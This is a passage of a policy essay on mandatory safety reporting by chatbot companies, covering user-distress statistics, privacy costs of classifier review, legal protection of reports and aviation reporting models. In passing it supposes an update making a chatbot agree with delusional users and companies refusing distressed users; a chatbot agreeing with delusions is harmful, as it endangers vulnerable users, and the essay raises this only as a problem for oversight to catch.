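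Researchers could check the figures most safely by working on the company's secure computers and taking away only totals. They could re-run the classifier, try other definitions and check whether the results hold for different languages. Letting researchers download millions of private conversations would be reckless even with the names removed, because people describe their jobs, towns and families in enough detail to identify themselves.

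### Public reports and private conversations

New York's surgeons had a reason to avoid sick patients because the public could see their death rates. If only a regulator saw a chatbot company's figures, the company would have less reason to fear headlines and turn distressed users away, but outsiders couldn't compare companies or spot mistakes. It makes more sense to publish the figures, including the refusal rate, and let only the auditor and regulator see conversations and the details of the classifier.

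American health agencies often withhold counts below about 10 or 11 so that nobody can recognise an individual patient. Withholding one number isn't always enough. If a chatbot company reports nine known deaths, states that seven were adults, and withholds the number of teenagers, anyone can work out that it was two. The company would have to withhold the adult figure as well or publish only the total. It should still give the regulator the full breakdown, because withholding small counts to protect grieving families could otherwise conceal a cluster of deaths among children.

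Producing the figures also intrudes on users' privacy. A classifier has to scan people's most private conversations, although OpenAI and other large companies already do this for safety. The main additional intrusion is that people read some of the chats. Suppose a service has a billion users, and for each report clinicians read the chats of 1,000 flagged users and 20,000 others. If the classifier flags 0.22% of users, a flagged user has about a one in 2,200 chance of having their chats read, and anyone else has about a one in 50,000 chance.

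Those are small risks, but people might react to the scanning itself. If users hear that strangers read conversations about suicide, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, and the reported distress rate will fall even though users feel no better. Letting users opt out would be fairer but would cause a similar bias, since people with something painful to hide are probably more likely to opt out. The company could at least publish how many opt out. A law should also require the company to remove names before anyone reads a conversation, and bar it from using the classifier's labels for advertising or giving them to insurers.

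### Whether reports can be used in court

Companies that already face lawsuits will worry that each report gives plaintiffs more evidence. If the law doesn't limit how reports can be used in court, their lawyers will press them to look for as few cases of harm as possible. But a company could keep evidence out of court by including it in a report if the limits are too broad.

American road safety law has a reasonable compromise. Local governments that want federal money to fix dangerous roads have to identify them, and a federal law stops plaintiffs from using the resulting studies in court. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), but only for information that an agency compiled or collected for the safety programme. Plaintiffs can still get a report from the police if officers wrote it for their own purposes.

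Applied to chatbots, this rule would keep a company's distress rate and its analysis of its failures out of a trial, but a bereaved family could still obtain the conversation log and the company's ordinary emails about it. The public could still read the report. However, the report might contain a family's best evidence that the company knew about a dangerous fault, and the family couldn't use it at trial. A narrower rule, like the American provision that a drug safety report isn't necessarily an admission, would be fairer to families but would do less to encourage companies to look for problems.

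Aviation goes further in protecting people who report problems. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it from someone else. NASA has received more than two million reports.

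NASA's programme works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone, so pilots have little to fear from reporting to it. But it is voluntary and protects individuals, which makes it a poor model for a company's statistics and a much better one for reports from engineers and reviewers at chatbot companies. Someone who notices that an update has made the chatbot agree with delusional users could tell an independent body without risking their job, and the regulator could check whether the problem appears in the company's next report.

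Aviation handles crashes outside this confidential system. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and the board publishes what it finds. Plaintiffs suing for damages can generally use its investigators' factual reports, but not the board's conclusions about the cause. A chatbot law could similarly keep a company's own analysis of what went wrong out of court without protecting the facts about each reported death.
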